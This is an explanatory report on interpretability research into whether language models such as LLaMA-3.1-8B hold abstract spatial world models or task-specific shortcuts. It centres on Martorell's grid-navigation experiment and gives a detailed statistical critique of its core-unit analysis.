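# Shared spatial units in language models and the case for abstract world models

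## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Although they learn only from text, many of these models can follow directions and work out which object is to the left of another. Researchers disagree about whether training produces one internal model of space that serves every spatial question or many separate tricks that each work for only one kind of question. Both would give the same answers to familiar questions, so much of the research on this problem involves examining the numbers inside the network.

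In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, guide an agent across a 5×5 grid towards a goal. At each step, a text describes where the agent and the goal are, and the model answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. A move is correct if it brings the agent closer to the goal, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Some numbers inside the model vary with the agent's column, and others with whether the chosen move is correct. Martorell then gave the same model everyday questions, one of which begins in a library with a table to the left and a bookshelf to the right. If the numbers that tracked the agent's progress also respond to the bookshelf, they may be part of something the model uses for space in general; if not, they may be specific to the grid game.

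### Reading the numbers inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of steps called *layers*. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. A *unit* is one entry at one layer, so the model has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Martorell calls them "parameters" or "neurons", which can mislead because a unit's value changes with the input, unlike the model's eight billion trained weights, which stay fixed after training.

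The simplest way to connect a unit with a spatial fact is to check whether they rise and fall together. The invented values below are the activations of three units when the agent stands in each of five columns.

| Agent's column (x) | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 4 |
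| 5 | 0.9 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Correlation with x | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. For unit A, multiplying each value's distance from the average (0.5) by its column's distance from the middle column (3) and adding the products gives 2.0. Dividing by √(10 × 0.46), which puts every correlation on the same scale, gives 0.93. One can also estimate the column, x, from the unit's value. The best-fitting line is x = 3 + 4.35 × (value − 0.5), so a value of 0.8 gives an estimate of column 4.3.

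A correlation like this can arise by chance or from the text of the prompt. With 131,072 units and the usual 5% threshold, about 6,550 would pass by chance even if none had anything to do with space, so Martorell tightened the threshold in proportion to the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). If the prompt gives the agent's position as a number, a unit that responds to the digit 4 will correlate with column 4 even though it has no connection with space. Martorell therefore wrote every grid in six *input formats*. Two give coordinates, two draw the grid with symbols or words, and two describe it in prose. A *core unit* is one that correlates significantly with the same spatial variable in all six formats.

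Units B and C show why looking at single units can miss things. Neither tells us much about the column, but their sum gives it exactly. A weighted combination of units is a *direction*, and a model may well store a variable along a direction that no single unit reveals. To find directions, researchers train a *linear probe*, which predicts the variable as a weighted sum of all the numbers in the hidden state:

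predicted x = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Here the h's are the units, and training adjusts the w's and b to make the errors small. Researchers then score the probe on examples it has not seen, often with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

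A probe with 4,096 weights can learn some of the geography itself from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) describe this problem in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, where they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states. Suppose the model has only an on/off direction for each country. The probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and place every town at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a map, but the probe would have learned the latitudes from its training data, not from the model. Even if the hidden states do contain the coordinates, the model may never use them.

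To test whether a model uses information in its hidden state, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. *Ablation* sets chosen units to zero or to their average values. *Activation patching* replaces part of the hidden state with its value from another input. For example, researchers can run a prompt that has the agent in column 1, patch in values from a prompt that has the agent in column 5, and check whether the answer changes to suit column 5. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to test whether a model's output shifts towards a chosen relation such as "above".

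A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active parts at a time. Each part corresponds to a direction, called a *feature*, which researchers can ablate just as they ablate units. To compare two tasks, researchers can select the units or features that matter for each. The *overlap* is the share of the first task's selection that also appears in the second's.

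### Two accounts of what next-word prediction produces

On the more optimistic account, a model that has to compress an enormous amount of text benefits from learning something about the process that produced it. Gurnee and Tegmark describe it this way and count their maps of place names as evidence. Many readers of the Othello work take the same view. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and five co-authors, tested whether a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello memorises surface statistics or represents the process behind the moves, and reported signs that it represents the board internally. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a much stronger claim. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that a network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world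 and of people's hopes and motivations.

Tehenan and colleagues also repeat a theoretical argument that a system that interacts optimally with an environment must encode a model of it. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem of this kind in 1970. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the Othello research, consider its premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. That seems right, so the support for the first account is mainly experimental.

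The rival account is that models collect surface regularities. Gurnee and Tegmark trace it to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Student researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 proposed a more specific version. They conjectured that the model works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are each unreliable alone but almost always right in combination. This claim differs from Bender and Koller's because a model made of local rules can still represent the board, even though it lacks a single compact procedure for computing it.

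A *task-specific shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers in one task or format by relying on regularities that don't hold outside it. Mitchell's examples come from older systems. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to associate rulers in the pictures with malignancy, and a program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. On Martorell's grid, the rule "if the goal's first number is larger than the agent's, answer RIGHT" works for coordinates but can't be applied to a drawing.

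The second account has kept its defenders. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), reviews the Othello work and concludes that the evidence for emergent abstract world models in language models is not yet strong. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that the sequence models they tested behave as if they had task-specific heuristics. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* takes the same line about language models in general. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, contrasts them with classical AI, in which programmers built the model explicitly: Alan Turing's chess program of the 1940s updated its representation of the world after every move. Yann LeCun goes furthest. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he holds that models which generate text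 one token at a time lack world models in principle. The survey itself calls the matter contested, as do Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*

Both accounts can be partly true of the same network. Li and colleagues think that many networks probably combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and Mitchell suspects that people do too. The remaining dispute is over which of the two produces the answer when a question is unlike anything in training.

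### What counts as a world model

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model." Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. A map of the solar system can also show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Researchers who claim or deny that a system has a world model are often thinking of different levels of this scale.

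Gurnee and Tegmark use "world model" to mean a "compact, coherent, and interpretable" model of the process that generated the training data. The important condition here is compactness. A collection of a thousand local rules would not meet the definition, however accurate it was.

In reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The agent can then try out a plan before acting on it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943, before the field existed, that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality for this purpose. On the 5×5 grid, such a model would have to represent that RIGHT takes the agent from column 2 to column 3, not just that the agent is in column 2.

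Li and colleagues deliberately ask for less. Their world model is a decodable map of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Let w be a state of the world, here a grid with its agent and goal. An observation function α turns w into the text of the prompt, and the network's first layers, f₁, turn the text into a hidden state. The hidden state contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

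g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The equation requires that reading the agent's coordinates off the hidden state with g give approximately the same result as reading them off the grid with φ. A linear probe is the usual choice for g. Both functions have to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could extract almost anything.

They then add conditions that rule out trivial successes. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input, and *emergent* if no equally simple function could compute it from the output. It is *causal* if its value predicts some aspect of what the network does. It is *local* if it operates only for some states of the world, such as those in one game. Li and colleagues speculate that a local world model may be the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

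The "learned" condition matters for Martorell's grid because a coordinate prompt already contains the agent's column as a number. Finding the column in the hidden state may therefore show little more than that the network kept its input. Whether a move is correct is harder to read directly from the prompt, because it depends on the agent, the goal and the move together and can't be computed as a weighted sum of the coordinates.

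All of these definitions except the compact one allow a map that works in only one setting. Martorell's question needs a stricter definition. He defines an abstract model of space as internal activations that contain spatial information and do not vary with prompting or context. This report adds the requirement of use. From here on, an *abstract world model* means an internal representation of a situation that keeps its structure across wordings and tasks and that the model uses to answer.

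A finding can therefore meet some criteria for a world model and not others. Mitchell grants that the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT is causal and relevant to the task, since editing it changes the predicted moves, but she denies that anyone has shown it to be abstract or easy for the network to use. Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world is decodable, but they say it is not a dynamic causal model. Li and colleagues doubt that, without further work, the map even counts as learned in their sense, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a good deal of geography.

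Correct answers alone don't show whether a system has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that one could write a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say it has a model of the game.

### What each account predicts

Both accounts predict that some units will correlate with the agent's position in the task where researchers looked for them, but their predictions differ when something changes.

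| Test | If the model relies on an abstract world model | If it relies on task-specific shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Change of format: the same grid as coordinates, a drawing or prose | The same units or directions carry the position, and a probe trained on one format works on another | Each format has its own units, and probes fail outside the format they were trained on |
| Change of task: from the grid to the library | The same representation distinguishes left from right in the room, and new questions about a familiar state need little extra training | Shared units respond at most to shared words or topics, and new questions need new rules |
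| Intervention: editing the represented position | Answers change as if the agent had moved, in every format and task that depends on its position | Answers change in one task only, change incoherently or stay the same |
| Changed world: a blocked street, a larger board | Answers adapt to the change, with a modest loss of accuracy | Accuracy falls sharply wherever the old regularities no longer hold |

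Accuracy across formats is a weaker guide to how a model represents space than the first row might suggest. A model could represent space well and still fail on a grid drawn in symbols because it misreads the prompt.

In the second row, a unit's activity is weak evidence. The grid task asks for answers such as LEFT and RIGHT, and the library question contains the words "left" and "right", so a unit that responds to those words would be active in both. Vafa and colleagues propose a more demanding test. They take a world with a finite number of states, such as the cells of a grid, and assign each cell a 0 or a 1 at random. They train the model on a few examples of this new task, look at its predictions for other inputs, and repeat the process with new assignments. "Right, then up" and "up, then right" lead to the same cell in the open grid, so a model that organises its inputs by cell should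 consistently give them the same label. It should also give different cells different labels reasonably often, because otherwise a model that always answered 0 would pass.

The fourth row has the clearest practical stakes. Quanta Magazine gives robustness as the reason to want a coherent model even when heuristics already work. Its example is a network that gives directions in Manhattan after researchers block 1% of the streets. A street map is still usable with one street crossed out, but a stored habit of turning left at a certain corner can't adjust to the closure.

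Negative results need careful interpretation, especially in the third row. If researchers silence a set of units and the model performs as before, the units may be irrelevant, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Failure on a new task is also ambiguous, because a local world model, in Li and colleagues' sense, would fail when the task changes even though it is a real model of the grid.

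## Units that track position and correct moves in a grid task

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single spatial units in a language model before Martorell did, using real places. Their probes for latitude and longitude used 39,585 place names, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model. On names the probes had not seen, R² ranged from 0.88 for the smallest model (7 billion weights) to 0.91 for the largest (70 billion). Probes did much worse on places within New York City, where R² was 0.22 to 0.36.

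Gurnee and Tegmark then searched for "space neurons". Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the whole hidden state and writes its result back, so it responds to a direction in that state. They picked the neurons whose weights most resembled the direction their probes had found. Some of these predicted location fairly well on their own, for both cities and natural landmarks. The neurons had been trained only through next-word prediction, not on coordinates, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial features and uses them. But they don't think such neurons hold most of the spatial information. They expect models to spread most features over many neurons, and they treat one neuron's accuracy as a lower bound on what the model represents.

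They also switched off single neurons while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the worst case was a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, where the probability of the correct word, "Europe", fell to about a seventh. "Europe" was the correct word in five of the ten passages. The neuron therefore does affect something geographical, but a neuron that only separates Europe from everywhere else would produce much the same list, and its activity would also correlate with latitude and longitude.

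### Geography from word counts

A sceptic can reply that none of this needs a map, because nearby places turn up in the same texts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how far this goes. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur close together. Suppose that for place names

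Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two places and C depends on nothing else. They prove what follows for *word embeddings*, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and learns only from such counts. If the places lie at regular intervals, each main component of their vectors is a wave across the map, and the longest waves dominate. A long wave that is high in the west and low in the east is already a rough scale of longitude. A linear probe can refine it by adding a few shorter waves. US states are not evenly spaced, so for them Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically, and found good agreement with both word embeddings and the internal representations of a large language model.

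In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's places, but replaced Llama-2's hidden states with fixed vectors. Some are word vectors, averaged over the words in the place's name. Others represent Wikipedia articles, so two towns that share a name get different vectors. The table gives his results on held-out places that have an article vector.

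| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama-2 clearly does better, but R² overstates how much of a map it has. A predictor that gives every place its country's average coordinates reaches an R² of at least 0.96. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a linear model could predict from the country, R² fell to at most 0.01. But a probe trained on what was left still ranked places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.55.

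The probes also generalize poorly to places left out of their training data. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time, the probe's error on the 7B model rose from 0.07 to 0.17, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation he tested did worse than always guessing the continent's average position.

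Barenholtz shows that a high R² can't establish that Llama-2 has a map, but he leaves open whether it has one. Counts that depend on distance contain a map, and a network that compresses them may well end up with one. He did not test the space neurons, but the doubt seems to extend to them because Gurnee and Tegmark selected them for their resemblance to the probes.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, examined single activations without using a coordinate probe. They ran 20,343 place names from the UK, Italy and four US states through Mistral-7B, an open model about the same size as Martorell's, and recorded 4,096 activations partway through each of three layers. For each activation they calculated Moran's I, which works much like a correlation between a place's value and the average value of its neighbours. Of the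 12,288 activations, 1,841 (15%) had a significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

Some of this was bound to happen, because the prompts had the form "place, region" and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words, so places in one region partly shared their input. The more interesting units have values that rise steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts name only the town and its province. But one of these units also has high values throughout New York State and Northern Ireland, so it isn't responding to latitude.

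De Sabbata and colleagues' sparse autoencoder gave cleaner patterns, including one feature that is high across southern Italy and low elsewhere. Only 67 of its 32,768 features passed the Moran test, but 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name. Of the 155 or so that were ever active, more than 40% passed. The autoencoder had more features than training examples, however, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

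### The grid experiment

Word counts can't explain much on Martorell's grid, because the agent and the goal start in new places in each trial and their positions can't be learned from the training text. The main concern is now the text of the prompt, which has to include those positions in some form.

The agent starts at least two steps from the goal and has ten moves to reach it. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it was. After each move, the model receives the new state as another message in the same conversation, so the prompt also contains all earlier states and the model's earlier choices.

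Martorell's two coordinate formats are JSON (a standard way of writing data as labelled fields) and Chess Notation. Symbol Grid and Word Grid are drawn layouts, while Row Description and Column Description are in prose. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of 100 trials with JSON coordinates, but in only 30% with the best of the four formats without coordinates. It succeeded less than 20% of the time with Word Grid or Column Description. These percentages are rough, because a second set of 100 JSON trials with the unaltered model gave 59%.

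So the model failed most of the time in at least four of the six formats. This affects everything that follows, because a core unit has to pass in all six.

To examine the model's internals, Martorell recorded 50 more trials per format. Each trial supplied 3 to 10 pairs of a grid state and a chosen move, for a total of 150 to 500 pairs per format.

### Probes for the whole grid

Martorell first trained linear probes to reconstruct the whole grid from the hidden state, averaged over the words of the prompt. Each probe had 50 outputs, 25 for whether the agent was in each cell and 25 for whether the goal was. There was one probe for each combination of 32 layers and six formats, or 192 in total, each trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

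Every probe had an R² of 1.0 on the training data, but this is uninformative because a probe with 4,096 weights per output and at most 450 training examples can fit any targets perfectly, including random ones. On the test data, the probes beat null models that Martorell had trained on shuffled targets, as long as the format stayed the same. Since the prompt states the position, this is an easy test to pass. He describes splitting the data by pairs rather than by trials. If he split the pairs at random, many test states had near neighbours from the same conversation in the training set.

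The more informative test applied probes trained on one format to another, where they did no better than the null models. Martorell reports that formats of the same class produced more similar encodings, but he concludes that the representation of the grid depends mostly on the format.

The formats may still share a direction despite this result, because a constant offset can make R² negative even when a probe gets the order and spacing right. Suppose the true columns are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a probe moved to a new format predicts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is off by 3, so R² is 1 − 45/10 = −3.5. A change of format could easily add such a constant shift to the hidden state. Correlations for the transferred probes, or R² after subtracting each format's average, would better test whether the formats share a direction.

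### From 131,072 units to 286

The single-unit analysis is simpler. For each format and each unit, Martorell fitted a line

spatial fact = a + b × activation

using the activation at the moment the model produced its decision. The spatial fact might be the agent's column, or a 1 or 0 for whether the agent was at the border. After the Bonferroni correction, the p-value had to fall below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. The core units are those on all six formats' lists of passing units (a logical AND).

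| Spatial fact | Units that pass in all six formats | Share of all units | Where they are concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in one particular cell | 0 | 0% | – |
| Agent's column (x) | 448 | 0.34% | Intermediate and deep layers |
| Agent's row (y) | 258 | 0.20% | Layers nearest the input |
| Agent at the border | 373 | 0.28% | Layers 8–18 |
| Move is correct | 286 | 0.22% | Layers 12–22 |
| Move is correct, five of six formats enough | 1,560 | 1.19% | Middle layers |

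To estimate how many units would pass in all six formats by chance, Martorell shuffled the unit numbers within each layer, separately for each format, and counted again. For correct moves, 286 units passed in the real data and 12 after shuffling. The real counts for columns, rows and borders were also higher than the shuffled ones.

He reads the zero in the first row as a sign that the model has nothing like the *place cells* of animal brains, which fire when the animal is in one particular spot. The sample may be too small to support that reading. The agent could have been in an average cell only 6 to 20 times per format, and the correction for this test was 25 times stricter. Some cells had no significant units in some formats, and one such format is enough to make the overlap for that cell zero.

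A weak correlation can pass this strict threshold if there are enough pairs. With 500 pairs, a correlation of about 0.22 is enough, and with 150 pairs, about 0.40. A core unit may therefore share as little as 5% of its variation with the spatial fact. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the calculation treats all the pairs as independent when successive states in a trial differ by one step and share most of their prompt.

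A bigger problem is that the lists record only whether a unit passed, not the sign of b. A unit that rises as the agent moves right in JSON and falls as it moves right in a drawn grid would still count as a core unit for the column, even though no fixed rule could recover the column from it in both formats. Reporting the signs would be an easy and strong check, because if they were random, only one core unit in 32 would have the same sign in all six formats.

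Martorell argues that units near the input mostly reflect the prompt's wording, and that the concentration of core units in the middle layers is evidence of abstraction. By that argument, the 258 units that track the agent's row look least like an abstract representation, because they are concentrated near the input.

### How hard was the control to beat?

In the JSON format alone, 59.7% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's units, about 78,000, correlate significantly with whether the move is correct. It is very unlikely that most of the model is devoted to judging moves on a small grid. Martorell attributes these very large single-format counts mainly to the input text, because similar prompts produce similar activations, so anything that varies with the prompt will correlate with many units. The overlap across formats is meant to filter out these correlations, but the JSON test excludes only about 40% of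 units, so the filtering depends almost entirely on the other five formats.

Whether 286 is a lot depends on what one would expect without any spatial representation. Shuffling assumes that, within a layer, passing in one format has nothing to do with passing in another. That would be wrong if some units simply correlate with more things than others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60%, 50%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of units pass in the six formats. Shuffled lists would have about 16 units in common:

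131,072 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 16

Now suppose that none of the units represents space, but 2,000 of them are generally responsive, and each of those has a 70% chance of passing in any given format, whatever the spatial fact. About 235 of them (2,000 × 0.7⁶) will pass in all six. Including the other units that pass in all six by chance, the real overlap comes to nearly 250, while the shuffled overlap stays at 16. These figures are close to Martorell's, which were 286 for the real overlap and 12 for the shuffled one.

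Coordinates of the hidden state with unusually high variance are likely candidates for units that track position and correct moves. High variance doesn't by itself raise a coordinate's correlation with another variable, because correlation ignores scale. But *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested how well single coordinates could solve language tasks, in models that included the older BERT, and found that a coordinate's accuracy was strongly correlated with its variance. The variance is also unevenly distributed. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coordinate with the most variance accounts for about 9% of the total on average, and the top five for about 19%. If 4,096 coordinates shared the variance equally, each would have 0.02%.

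The most extreme coordinates can't be the whole explanation in Martorell's model, though. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. They found only 12 in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a close relative of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and in the models they studied, most such coordinates were not extreme in earlier layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in Llama-3-8B grow gradually and peak at only 30 to 40, against around 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Twelve coordinates in the last layer can't account for 286 units in the middle of the model. But a unit can be generally responsive without having extreme values, and nobody seems to have measured how many such units there are.

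A fairer control would shuffle unit numbers only among units with similar variance, or among units that respond about equally often to non-spatial facts, such as prompt length. If the real count were still far higher than the shuffled count, general responsiveness would no longer explain it well.

The 286 core units may include the same positions counted more than once. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, an arrangement called a *residual connection*. The value at position 1,000 after layer 15 is therefore its value after layer 14 plus whatever layer 15 adds. If that position correlates with correct moves in layer 14, it will often do so in the next few layers, and Martorell's method counts it again each time. In the extreme case, if every core unit lay in layers 12 to 22 and each position was counted in all eleven, the 286 units would come from just 26 positions.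 The real number is presumably higher.

This kind of persistence is well documented for unusually large values. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), whose tests include LLaMA-3.1-8B, traces most of the very largest activations to residual connections that carry them from layer to layer. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) finds 164 positions in LLaMA-3-8B that stand out in the attention components (the parts of a layer that move information between words) of three or more layers. Repeated counting means that the count overstates the number of separate findings, and that Martorell's significance tests, which compare real and shuffled counts layer by layer, treat neighbouring layers as more independent than they are. It doesn't explain why a position passes in all six formats.

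The size of the core group also depends heavily on how many of the six formats a unit must meet the criterion in. Requiring all six gives 286 units. Martorell relaxed the rule to five because the model did so badly in some formats, and the count rose to 1,560. He takes the increase as a sign that the strict rule misses real spatial units, but it could also be a sign that the boundary of the group is fairly arbitrary. The units are concentrated in the middle layers under both rules, which is probably the most robust result of the unit analysis.

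### What a core unit may be tracking

Even if a unit passes for good reasons, it may not represent the fact in its label. For example, some of the 448 units labelled for the agent's column may track only the direction of the goal. An agent in column 1 never needs to go left, and an agent in column 5 never needs to go right. If the agent and the goal are equally likely to be in any column, the correlation between the agent's column and the direction of the goal (−1 for left, 0 for the same column, 1 for right) is −0.63, which is far above the threshold in magnitude. A unit that distinguished only between "goal to the left" and "goal to the right" would pass as a column unit in every format without representing the agent's column. The word LEFT or RIGHT that the model is about to produce could have a similar effect, since the activations come from the moment of decision.

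"Correct move" is more ambiguous still. The model can't simply copy it from the prompt, but it goes together with several other things.

Confidence is the most obvious alternative explanation. Language models tend to give their correct answers a higher probability than their wrong ones, so a unit that tracked how certain the next word is, on any subject, would correlate with correct moves in all six formats. Some coordinates are known to follow a property of the next word other than its topic. For example, the outlier coordinates that Macocco and colleagues studied push models towards frequent words. Confidence would also resolve a puzzle in the spatial reading. Martorell took the activations while the model was producing its move, so it is unclear why the model would answer RIGHT if a unit represented RIGHT as a mistake. Either the unit has little influence on the choice, which would fit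 his finding that silencing the core units barely changed performance, or it represents something less specific than whether the move is correct.

A unit could also correlate with correct moves because it responds to the word the model chose. Suppose the model falls back on RIGHT whenever it can't parse a drawn grid. RIGHT will then be wrong more often than the other answers, so a unit that responds only to the word RIGHT will predict errors. In another format the fallback might be LEFT, and the same unit would predict correct moves. Because the method ignores the sign of the correlation, it would count the unit in both formats.

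The chance of a correct move also depends on the layout. Two of the four moves are correct when the agent and the goal are in different rows and columns, but only one is correct when they share a row or column. A model that guesses will be right twice as often in the first case, so a unit that responded to the distance between the agent and the goal, or to whether they are in line, could correlate with correctness. Such a unit would still be spatial, but it would not encode the move.

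Conversation length could also confound the result. A trial ends when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed trial continues to the tenth move. Late steps in the data therefore come mostly from trials that are going badly, and their moves are more likely to be wrong. A unit whose activation grew with the length of the prompt would predict incorrect moves in every format.

Martorell's regressions have the unit's activation as their only predictor, so they can't separate these possibilities. Adding the others would be straightforward:

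correct = a + b₁ × activation + b₂ × probability of the chosen word + b₃ × distance to goal + b₄ × step number

with a further term for each of the four possible answers. If b₁ stayed clearly above or below zero, with the same sign in all six formats, the unit would carry information about the move that confidence, distance, trial length and the word itself do not.

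## The same units on unrelated spatial questions

Several of the rival explanations for the core units apply only to the grid game, where a trial that goes badly lasts longer and the answer is always one of four words. Martorell argued that if the units work as a spatial world model, they should take part in spatial reasoning whatever the task. In his next experiment, he recorded the 286 units that correlate with correct moves in all six formats while LLaMA-3.1-8B processed everyday questions that didn't involve the grid.

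### From the grid to the library

Martorell put together 200 spatial prompts and 200 non-spatial ones. In the library prompt, which has a table on the left and a bookshelf on the right, the model is asked for a book from the shelf beside the window. The model replied that it would walk to the bookshelf beside the window, on its right, although the prompt doesn't specify which side the window is on. One non-spatial prompt describes a hard worker who wonders whether overwork leads to burnout, and the model discussed long hours and rest in its answer. Another is a riddle about a long-tailed jungle animal that likes bananas.

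For each prompt, Martorell averaged each unit's activation over all the input tokens. That gave every unit 400 averages, which he correlated with a label that is 1 for spatial prompts and 0 for the rest. With equal numbers of each kind, the correlation is

r = (mean on spatial prompts − mean on non-spatial prompts) / (2 × standard deviation over all prompts)

A unit that averages 0.30 on spatial prompts and 0.26 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.20, has an r of 0.10.

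He then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to see whether the 286 correlations tend to be above zero. The test ranks the correlations by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. Suppose five units have correlations of 0.30, −0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.05. The smallest, −0.05, gets rank 1 and the largest, 0.30, gets rank 5. The positive ranks add up to 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 and the negative ones to 4 + 1 = 5. W is usually the smaller sum, here 5. If the correlations tended in neither direction, the two sums would be about equal, so a W far below half the total is evidence that the correlations tend to fall on one side of zero.

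| Units | Number of units | W | p | Size of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 286 | 16,634 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 286 | 19,108 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Agent's position | about 720 | 129,291 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

W and p are Martorell's figures. The last column and the number of position units are not in his paper but follow from W and p. (The lists for columns and rows contain at most 706 units between them, so he probably included border units as well.)

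The correct-move units passed the test, but the position units did not. Martorell's abstract doesn't distinguish between them. He gives the agent's position and the correctness of a move as examples of what the units track, and then describes the units as "also activated by unrelated spatial reasoning tasks".

He reports both results in the body of the paper. He concludes that the correct-move units process spatial information independently of the task, and that abstract spatial reasoning has more to do with predicting outcomes than with recording where things are. He adds that the units may not be exclusively spatial.

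### How strong is the result?

The "size of the lean" is the *rank-biserial correlation*, which is the difference between the two rank sums as a share of their total. The ranks of 286 units add up to 286 × 287 / 2 = 41,041, so for the correct-move units it is

1 − 2 × 16,634 / 41,041 = 0.19

It would be 0 if the two sums were equal and 1 if every unit had a positive correlation. For the correct-move units, positive correlations make up about 59% of the rank total, compared with 50% if the two sums were equal. At least 66 of the 286 units must have had lower values on spatial prompts than on the others, because fewer negative correlations couldn't produce a W that large. W depends only on signs and ranks, so it would be the same if every correlation were ten times weaker.

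Martorell contrasts this result with the random units, which did not lean significantly. But a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another do not show that the groups differ. If the units were independent and had no lean, W would average about 20,520 with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The correct-move units are 2.8 standard deviations from that average and the random ones 1.0. For the difference between them,

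z = (2.78 − 1.01) / √2 ≈ 1.25

which gives p ≈ 0.21. A gap of this size between two groups would be unremarkable even if the correct-move units were no different from any others in their layers.

This calculation assumes that the random units also leaned towards spatial prompts. Martorell doesn't give their direction, and it can't be inferred from W if W is the smaller sum. If they leaned the other way, z would be about 2.7 and p about 0.007, so the comparison with the control depends on this direction. He also gives only one W for the random units, which suggests that he drew one set. It would be better to draw a thousand sets and count how many lean as far as the correct-move units do.

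The difference between correct-move and position units is slightly better supported. By the same calculation, it is about 2.2 standard errors, or p ≈ 0.03. But the two groups are concentrated in different layers, which could also explain the difference.

All of these p-values are too small, probably by a lot, because they treat 286 units as 286 separate pieces of evidence. The units belong to one model reading the same 400 prompts. If a few of the spatial prompts happen to be unusual, they will shift the correlations of many units at once. When n units have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean grows by a factor of roughly

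1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 286 units, a ρ of 0.0035 doubles the variance. That would reduce the z of 2.8 to about 2.0, near the usual significance threshold.

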